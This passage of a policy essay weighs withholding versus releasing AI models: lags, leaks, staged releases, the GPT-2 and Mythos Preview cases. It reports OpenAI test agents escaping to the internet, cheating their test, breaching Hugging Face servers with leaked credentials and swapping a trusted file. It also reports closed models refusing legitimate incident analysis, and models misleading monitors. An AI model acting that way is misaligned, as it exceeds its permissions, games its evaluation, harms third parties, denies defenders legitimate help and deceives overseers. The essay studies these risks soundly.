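Rebuilding is the slowest route, and the hardest to prevent because it needs no contact with the original. Rivals train their own system, guided by whatever they know about the first one, which may be only that it exists. Once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that it can be done and can put more money into trying.

Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested something close to this in the 1960s. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified publications. Two began in 1964, and when one left, another replaced him. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's specialists worked out what would have happened and told them. They finished in 1967 after about three person-years of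 work. The specialists apparently found the design credible, and one of the physicists, David Dobson, later recalled a senior colleague telling him the explosion would have been on the scale of Hiroshima.

Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible and roughly what kinds of design had worked. Secrecy about the remaining details delayed them by only a few years. But the laboratory did not give the same task to a second team that lacked this knowledge, so we can't tell how much time the knowledge saved. By the 1960s the physicists also had better textbooks and computers, and the specialists' answers spared them any failed experiments. They also did not have to obtain the plutonium or uranium, which is usually the hardest part of making a bomb.

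Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI. Epoch AI's essay describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes training with several times less computing power. But even a rival who completely understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently have a lot left to work out.

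People who download a leading AI model can use it but mostly lack the means to build a better one. Secrecy about methods therefore matters less than critics of OpenAI's early plan to be open feared, at least while large amounts of computing power remain scarce. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, those critics assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had the algorithm would have their own leading laboratory.

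### When another developer releases first

A developer can keep its own secrets perfectly and still find that a competitor has published an equivalent model. If each of *n* developers has such a model and independently publishes it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If five developers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of releasing the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent. The model therefore has a good chance of coming out even if every developer is cautious.

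*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision tends to fall to the member most optimistic about the action, who has often made the largest mistake. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or greedy. Suppose that a release would do one unit of harm, and that five developers independently estimate its value, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. Each publishes if its own estimate is positive. A single developer would publish about 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five would is 58 per cent.

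Developers do not decide independently. If they all rely on the same safety test, they will tend to make the same mistake, which lowers the chance that exactly one releases the design. One release can also prompt others. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese laboratories followed DeepSeek's example after it published R1, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models. Companies can also become less open, as Meta did when it moved away from releasing all its best models. A value of *p* estimated from last year's behaviour may therefore be badly wrong this year.

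### How far open models lag behind

How far open models lag behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how long all these routes take together. Epoch AI estimated this lag using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from January to May 2026, it took that day's best open model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one rather than be statistically indistinguishable from it.

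A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers only hacking. AISI also measured the lag in hacking, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
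| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests suggest that open models' scores overstate their ability when their developers could study the test questions. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low. Another is that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and the index can't include those. In a slightly different comparison, Just Security puts the lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months on average since 2023.

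Anyone deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long rivals will take to match it. Most of these figures instead measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. They are equal only if everyone progresses steadily.

The lag can differ a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released in April 2026, scored 149.9 and 151.6. By those scores, the two companies took about eight months to catch up with GPT-5, twice the four-month average. The scores are uncertain enough that they may have caught up earlier, but a developer shouldn't treat the average as a prediction for its own next model. AISI similarly warns that the earlier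 lag may not apply to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because their hacking abilities were such a large advance.

Developers sold access to almost all of these closed models, so rivals could distil them. Other things being equal, rivals should take longer to match a model that its developer kept entirely private, and they might not even know that such a model was possible.

### Calculating the delay

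A simple model combines these routes. Suppose that *n* rivals each need *m* months on average to replicate a design, that their chances of finishing in any month are constant and independent, and that leaks happen at a constant rate of *λ* a month. The rates add up, so the average time until somebody else has the design is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{n/m+\lambda}$$

If four rivals each need 24 months on average and nothing leaks, the first succeeds after 6 months on average. The wait is much shorter than 24 months because it ends when the fastest rival succeeds. If leaks also occur at a rate of one every 30 months, the total rate becomes 4/24 + 1/30, or 1/5 per month, and the average delay falls to 5 months.

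In this example, perfect security would extend the delay by only one month, because rivals would soon rebuild the system anyway. If there were only one rival and it needed 60 months to rebuild the system, the same leak rate would cut the delay from 60 months to 20. Security is therefore most valuable to a developer with a long lead, whose weights are also the most worth stealing.

The six-month answer depends heavily on the assumption of constant rates. That assumption gives each rival a 4 per cent chance of finishing in the first month, which is absurd if training alone takes three. It also makes rivals' times vary enormously, so that one of the four is usually very quick. Other assumptions with the same 24-month average give quite different results, even without any leaks:

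| Time each of four rivals needs | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|
| Constant chance each month | 6 months |
| At least 3 months, then a constant chance each month | 8¼ months |
| Anywhere from 18 to 30 months, all equally likely | About 20 months |
| All four finish at the same moment | 24 months |

The assumption that rivals progress independently is also doubtful. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and depend on similar chips, so whatever speeds up or slows down one often does the same to the others. Their progress is therefore closer to the bottom row than the top one. Rates also change over time. They rise when somebody publishes a key method or when AI speeds up research, and fall when a developer blocks distillation.

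The formula estimates when a second organisation will have the design, which may be long before the public does. If each of the four rivals has a 10 per cent chance of publishing its copy, the chance that at least one of them will is only 34 per cent. A developer worried about criminals should count only the routes by which criminals could get the model, while one worried about a particular government should count that government's spies and laboratories and may be able to ignore everyone else.

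### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends mostly on what people do with it. Suppose a public model would cause 10 units of harm a month until defenders finished 12 months of protective work. If they start when the model is released, the total harm is 120 units. If the developer withholds the model for five months and defenders work during that time, only seven months of harm remain, so the total falls to 70. If nobody prepares during the delay, the total is still 120, but the harm starts five months later.

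AISI treats the lag in hacking as preparation time of this kind, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first for this purpose, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes. But a fix protects users only once it is installed on their machines. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A delay that ends before most people have updated their software may do little good.

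In biology, preparing defences may take much longer than any delay a developer can expect. Amodei worries that a capable model could help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. A delay of six months would cover only a small part of that work. It would still usefully postpone the danger, and it might give governments time to agree on restrictions that last longer.

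A delay has no value once people can download another model that would do the same harm. For example, others had made alternatives to GPT-2 available by the time OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought that hacking had reached that point in June 2026. He was probably too early, since CAISI found the following month that the best open model was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. But his argument will apply to Mythos Preview as soon as an open model matches it.

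Withholding also gains no time against someone who already has a copy. If a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights, withholding them may still protect the public from criminals, but the developer can't count delaying that government as a benefit.

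## What withholding costs and what it does not prevent

A developer who withholds a model to keep it from a few dangerous people also keeps it from everyone else, including people who would have looked for its faults or used it to defend themselves. The model still exists inside the company and can do harm from there.

### Research and scrutiny from outside

Much of what researchers know about emergent misalignment comes from models that anyone can download. Nadaf found the persona directions by reading and editing the activations inside a Qwen model, and Sturgeon and colleagues needed the same access to Llama for their truth probe. Customers of a closed model see only its answers, so they couldn't run either experiment on it without the company's help.

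In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons why secrecy might damage safety research more than other research, even though it also stops outsiders from making a system more powerful. He thought developers could fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about the abilities. If so, outsiders with less motive for optimism would improve safety research more than other research. Safety also benefits everyone, so outsiders may care about it more, relative to performance, than a company's own staff do. The opposite could be true for an unusually conscientious developer.

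There are ways to get these benefits without publishing the weights. Bostrom wanted developers to share safety techniques and be open about their goals and governance, but he was much more worried about publishing code and scientific methods as advanced AI came close. A developer can also let chosen testers study a withheld model, though the developer decides how much they see and for how long. According to a source in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get as little as five days. Five days may be enough to run existing tests, but it is hardly enough to develop new ones.

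### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

People who defend computers or public health may need the same knowledge as those who attack them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research increases its misuse and when it helps prevent it. They set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, which could outweigh a loss of security.

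Publication mainly helps attackers who could apply a discovery but wouldn't have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of an AI design. Published code mainly helps less skilled attackers, since skilled ones could write their own from the scientific paper, while published weights help those who can't afford to train the model. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a good defence is possible, how many more people would work on one after publication, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

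Publishing software flaws does well by these standards. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided, so keeping it secret doesn't protect users for long. Publishing how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders less, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV), and where no defence is possible, publication can't speed one up. The contrast is clearer still with nuclear weapons, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

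A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that successful attacks happen at a rate of *a* a month until defenders have protected everyone, which takes *T* months. The total number of attacks is *a* times *T*. Publication raises *a* and shortens *T*, so it reduces the total only if

$$a_{\text{published}}\, T_{\text{published}} < a_{\text{secret}}\, T_{\text{secret}}$$

With invented figures, in which publication makes attacks five times as frequent in both fields:

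| | Months to protect everyone if secret | Months if published | Attacks if published, relative to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 12 | 1 | 5 × 1/12, or about 0.4 times |
| Dangerous virus | 60 | 48 | 5 × 48/60, or 4 times |

Publication shortens the work on the virus by a year, slightly more than the 11 months it saves on the software flaw, but still makes matters four times worse. The calculation also treats all attacks as equally bad, which makes publication in biology look better than it is, because a single attack there could start a pandemic. Bostrom adds that if an organism is cheap to make and extremely costly to defend against, the chance that someone eventually releases it rises as more independent groups become able to make it.

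Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed the habits of computer security without checking whether they fitted. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a weakness that no software patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

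They were writing before language models could hack. Hacking is now one of the main worries about AI, which brings part of the problem back to software, where defence is easiest. But publishing a flaw shows programmers what to repair, whereas publishing a model that finds flaws lets every attacker search for them in everything, including old equipment that nobody updates. Defenders can run the same search and may well gain the advantage, provided that they start early and their fixes reach users quickly. GLM-5.3 was able to turn Firefox's fixes into attacks before users had installed them, which is a reason to doubt that fixes will arrive quickly enough.

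### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a defender was short of tools while under attack from models that OpenAI had kept off the internet. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release, and partly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, but only with safeguards.

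OpenAI had warnings. In May, during training, agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began leaving one another notes in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the installation service. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling such incidents had not realised that the agents were communicating with one another.

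By the next day agents were back on the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 sets of login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution.

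METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

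Much of this effort did not even serve the agents' own goal. Most had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents resembled Omohundro's chess robot more than his murderous system, since nobody had given them a hostile goal and they did damage in pursuit of a test score.

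Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders, and told the public on 16 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July. The company connected its model to the intrusion the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July. By 25 July it had locked away the research model's weights and stopped all training and use of the model, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

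Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attackers had done. The leading closed models refused because the record was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

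This is the best evidence that restrictions on models can hurt defenders. It comes from the victim, Hugging Face, which had nothing to gain from the attack, although its business depends on open models. Its staff said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. If that access had been in place earlier, the refusals might not have mattered, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attackers' data to an outside company.

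Publishing the research model would not have prevented the attack and would have let anyone else run it without safeguards. But the incident shows that a model can harm the public before it is released.

The incident also showed the limits of outside scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives demanded details because OpenAI's first account gave only a basic overview. The full report followed five weeks later. OpenAI also set the period that METR and Redwood covered, 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. METR has since called for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deceived their users, escaped from tests or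 otherwise misbehaved.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Three days after OpenAI's admission, a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models, mainly in response to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). More than 70 companies signed at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The later list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

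The signatories argue that universities and small companies can adapt an open-weight model without paying for training or for a leading closed model, and can keep their data to themselves. They also expect open weights to lower prices through competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company can, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and pay for computing power and shared test tools instead.

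Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips they run on, cloud companies rent those chips out, and start-ups want cheap models to build on. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their own best models closed. The economic case is still fairly strong. The safety case is weaker because it relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software. People who find a flaw in open code can usually see the faulty lines and write a fix, but they may have no way to repair a fault they find in a model's weights.

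Dario Amodei replied within days on the website of his company, Anthropic. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban, and said open-weight models are a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses, and would not address his main worry, authoritarian governments with powerful models of their own. He agreed with the signatories about wider access and customer control, and about competition for at least some uses. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology.

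Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic competes with open-weight models, so its interests deserve the same suspicion as Nvidia's, but this rule would bind Anthropic too. The signatories also favour testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to look for the harm before they publish. For most software flaws, waiting for demonstrated harm may be tolerable because people can repair the damage. For a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, the demonstration would come too late because the weights would already be public.

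### Dependence on a few suppliers, and their power

Some evidence supports the signatories' warning about single points of failure. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a dispute with the American government took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Customers had no copy of their own to fall back on. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model in this way. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow uses such as mass surveillance. The label restricted military agencies and defence contractors from using its products.

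A customer can reduce the danger by using several closed suppliers, or by keeping a weaker open model in reserve. Open models can also create a common weakness. Bostrom pointed out that openness makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code and methods, so their systems may all contain the same flaw. Similarly, a fault in one popular open-weight model could persist in thousands of products built on it.

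Withholding designs can also concentrate power, which is a more serious problem that a backup supplier doesn't address. If a few companies keep the most capable models to themselves, they may gain an advantage that nobody else can match. Bostrom agreed that openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But publishing designs would not spread power evenly. Once everyone has the same methods, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, mostly people and governments that are already rich.

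Openness also makes races closer. Bostrom imagined a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with rivals just behind may have to choose between skipping the work and letting somebody less careful take the lead. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind in early 2026, which suggests that a leader that paused for six months would already lose its lead. Bostrom tentatively concluded that closer competition, on balance, makes the worst outcomes harder to avoid. His conclusion depends on the leader using its lead to be careful, which outsiders can't easily check.

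Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with restrictions on using it to develop frontier AI, while its own researchers used Fable and the more powerful Mythos for that work. Anthropic cited national security and its ban on building competing systems as reasons. The article quotes an X user's observation that a company sincerely worried about safety and a company entrenching its power would often do the same things, but it treats the question of who should make such decisions as more important. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the reverse rule, in which the laboratory with the best model could not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. That would stop the leader from pulling away, but it would also produce the close race that worried Bostrom.

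### Altering a secret design unnoticed

If a small change can make a good design harmful, that is a reason to keep the design from outsiders, but a dishonest employee or an intruder could make the same change. Altering the copy on the company's servers changes the model for every customer at once, whereas an outsider who retrains a published model alters only their own copy and must then persuade other people to use it.

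Customers would have trouble noticing. Suppose that an altered model gives a harmful answer with probability *q* and the original never does. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester needs *n* answers, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If a model misbehaves in 6 per cent of its answers, as GPT-4o did after the insecure-code training, 49 answers give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it misbehaves in one answer in a thousand, the same chance takes about 3,000 answers. Ordinary questions would not reveal misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger word, as in some of Betley's models.

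The nearest known case involved a developer altering its own service. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model silently passed some requests about AI development to a less capable one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company had disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document. AI researchers objected, and a day after the release Anthropic apologised and promised to make the switch visible. Criticism was able to change the policy because Anthropic had disclosed the alteration, which a saboteur wouldn't do.

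The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried something closer to sabotage. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted file in a test environment with one they controlled, so that later requests for the original could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. At Hugging Face, they modified a private collection of code and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never went into use. Hugging Face checked its public models and software packages and found no sign of tampering. Tampering there could have affected many people who download models from the site, so openness is not complete protection either.

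The easiest defence is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. A developer can calculate the hash when it finishes testing a model, give it to an outside body, and later check that the model it is running still matches. Publishing the hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can check it against the original in the same way.

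A hash would not reveal corrupted training data, though, because the harmful model would be the one on record and would pass every later check. Customers of a closed model also can't see which file the company is running, so someone independent would have to check. For both reasons, a developer who takes the premise seriously should also require a second person to approve changes to weights and training data, and should let outside inspectors examine the records as well as the model. Secrecy can make this oversight harder. RAND's proposal to divide knowledge among staff would reduce leaks, but it would also leave fewer colleagues able to notice a change that shouldn't be there.

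### Models that never leave the company

Developers still use models they don't release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data. A hidden fault in such a model could get into the company's software. It might also get into later models, since Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed through apparently clean data between models that started from the same weights. Nothing suggests that this has happened with Model 2.

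An internal model can also have weaker safeguards than a public one. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but it had switched them off for the test. A model may therefore endanger outsiders most before its release.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the evidence was that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Yeni Şafak reported that the employees were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to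 continue training new ones at all.

These accounts are anonymous and outsiders can't check them, but they fit what the companies have said publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already acknowledged "various degrees of misalignment" in its unreleased models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, according to IBTimes UK, that the company might delay or withhold models despite the expense, but warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, restricting a model to internal use is a poor safeguard when its developer can't control it. This would keep the model from criminals, but it would still work inside the company with access to code, computers and perhaps the internet. The developer would also have to restrict its staff's use of the model, or act before the model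 existed. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had done something like the latter when it delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen its security.

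## Choosing how much to release, and to whom

A developer has at least five choices between publishing everything about a model and never building it. These choices differ in whom they stop and in whether the developer can reverse them later.

### From full release to not building

| Option | Harm it blocks | What it lets through | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | Any use or alteration, and help with building a stronger successor | No |
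| Open weights without data or method | Cheap rebuilding and improvement by others | Any use or alteration of this model | No |
| Release in stages | Misuse of the later stages until they begin | Misuse of whatever is already out | Only the later stages, if each stage publishes weights |
| Hosted service | Private retraining and unwatched use | Jailbreaks, distillation, misuse that nobody spots in time | Yes, except for what customers have already taken |
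| Vetted access | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by approved users, or by whoever steals their accounts | Yes, with the same exception |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by staff, the model's own misbehaviour | Yes, unless the weights get out |
| Not building | Every harm this model would do | Similar harm from somebody else's model | Yes, by building it later |

Most "open" releases publish the weights but withhold the data and training method, which competitors want most. This is rather odd as a safety measure, because the weights are what criminals want most.

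Keeping the weights on its own machines makes the biggest difference to what a developer can undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading more than three million times a month.

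A developer can stage a release by size, by audience or by type of access. Casper and colleagues suggest offering fine-tuning as a service before publishing any weights. During this stage, the developer would deliberately not block harmful training data, to see what people will do once nobody can stop them. The stage has to last long enough for the developer to learn from it. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is enough time to find a crash but probably not a pattern of misuse. However, OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

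A hosted service can also give people a model's results without letting them talk to the model. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers submit their code for Mythos 5 to scan, and they receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the user cannot ask for an attack. The argument is sound, but a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too, and anyone can get open-source code, so the developer still has to check whose code a customer is submitting.

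Vetted access gets riskier as more organisations are approved. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting its account fall into the wrong hands, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Such a failure is less serious than a leak of the weights, because the developer can close the account.

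### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it worried about misuse. The model became famous for its convincing fake news, according to The Decoder. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, Mint reported. The evidence for the risk of misuse was mostly samples of fluent text.

At first OpenAI published only a version with 124 million parameters. In May it settled on a staged release, and it published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, presented the scheme to the US Congress in June as a prototype for responsible norms.

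In August, before the last stage, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing time. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had been much use, because the work was "very easily replicable", though she thought the precedent might help with later projects. A cost of $50,000 would deter a prankster but would hardly trouble a government that wanted to flood a rival's elections with propaganda, one of the more serious fears.

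When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their causes, but nobody had caught extremists doing it. Machine-written text isn't usually labeled, so some misuse probably went unnoticed. Still, any harm was too small to attract attention, and better models soon made GPT-2 irrelevant.

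No one can say whether the nine-month delay prevented anything. The decision at least had few drawbacks and was easy to reverse, and OpenAI did reverse it. Its weakness was that the earlier stages could not provide much evidence about the last one, because a small model may write clumsy propaganda when a model twelve times its size would write it well.

The Decoder describes how the industry then switched to testing models and adding safeguards before release instead of withholding them, an approach that lasted until 2026.

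### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives much more evidence than OpenAI had given for GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

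Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was more alarming than its ability to find them. The Decoder reports that in a test on flaws in Firefox, Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic couldn't publish the details of unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so it published cryptographic hashes of those details. Once a flaw is repaired and its details are public, anyone can calculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the same description in April.

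Outside tests supported the claim. Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.

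#### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The recipients were to use it for defence and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

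On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to another 150 or so organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements first. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools. If so, the 200 or so partners were at most 0.1 per cent of those who will need them.

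Someone has to choose the 0.1 per cent, and in this case a private company, Anthropic, did. Organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

#### The commercial interest

Anthropic built the model, ran most of the tests and stood to gain if people thought it was extraordinary. Mint notes that the company's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that participants would eventually pay five times the price of Opus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic confidentially filed to go public in early June, just over a week before it put a Mythos-class model on general sale.

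The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may be partly right about that, since Anthropic itself says that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws. But Anthropic's strongest evidence concerned turning flaws into attacks, where the difference between 2 successes and 181 is hard to explain as publicity. Mint also took the participation of Google, a direct competitor, as a sign that the threat was credible, but Google had a financial interest because its cloud service sells access to Mythos Preview.

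A commercial motive doesn't make the warning false. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months, which was presumably expensive, and got a good deal of attention and goodwill in return. Outsiders can't tell from this which motive was decisive.

#### What the delay achieved

The results depended heavily on who had to make the repairs. Companies that owned their code could act quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, were much slower.

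| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
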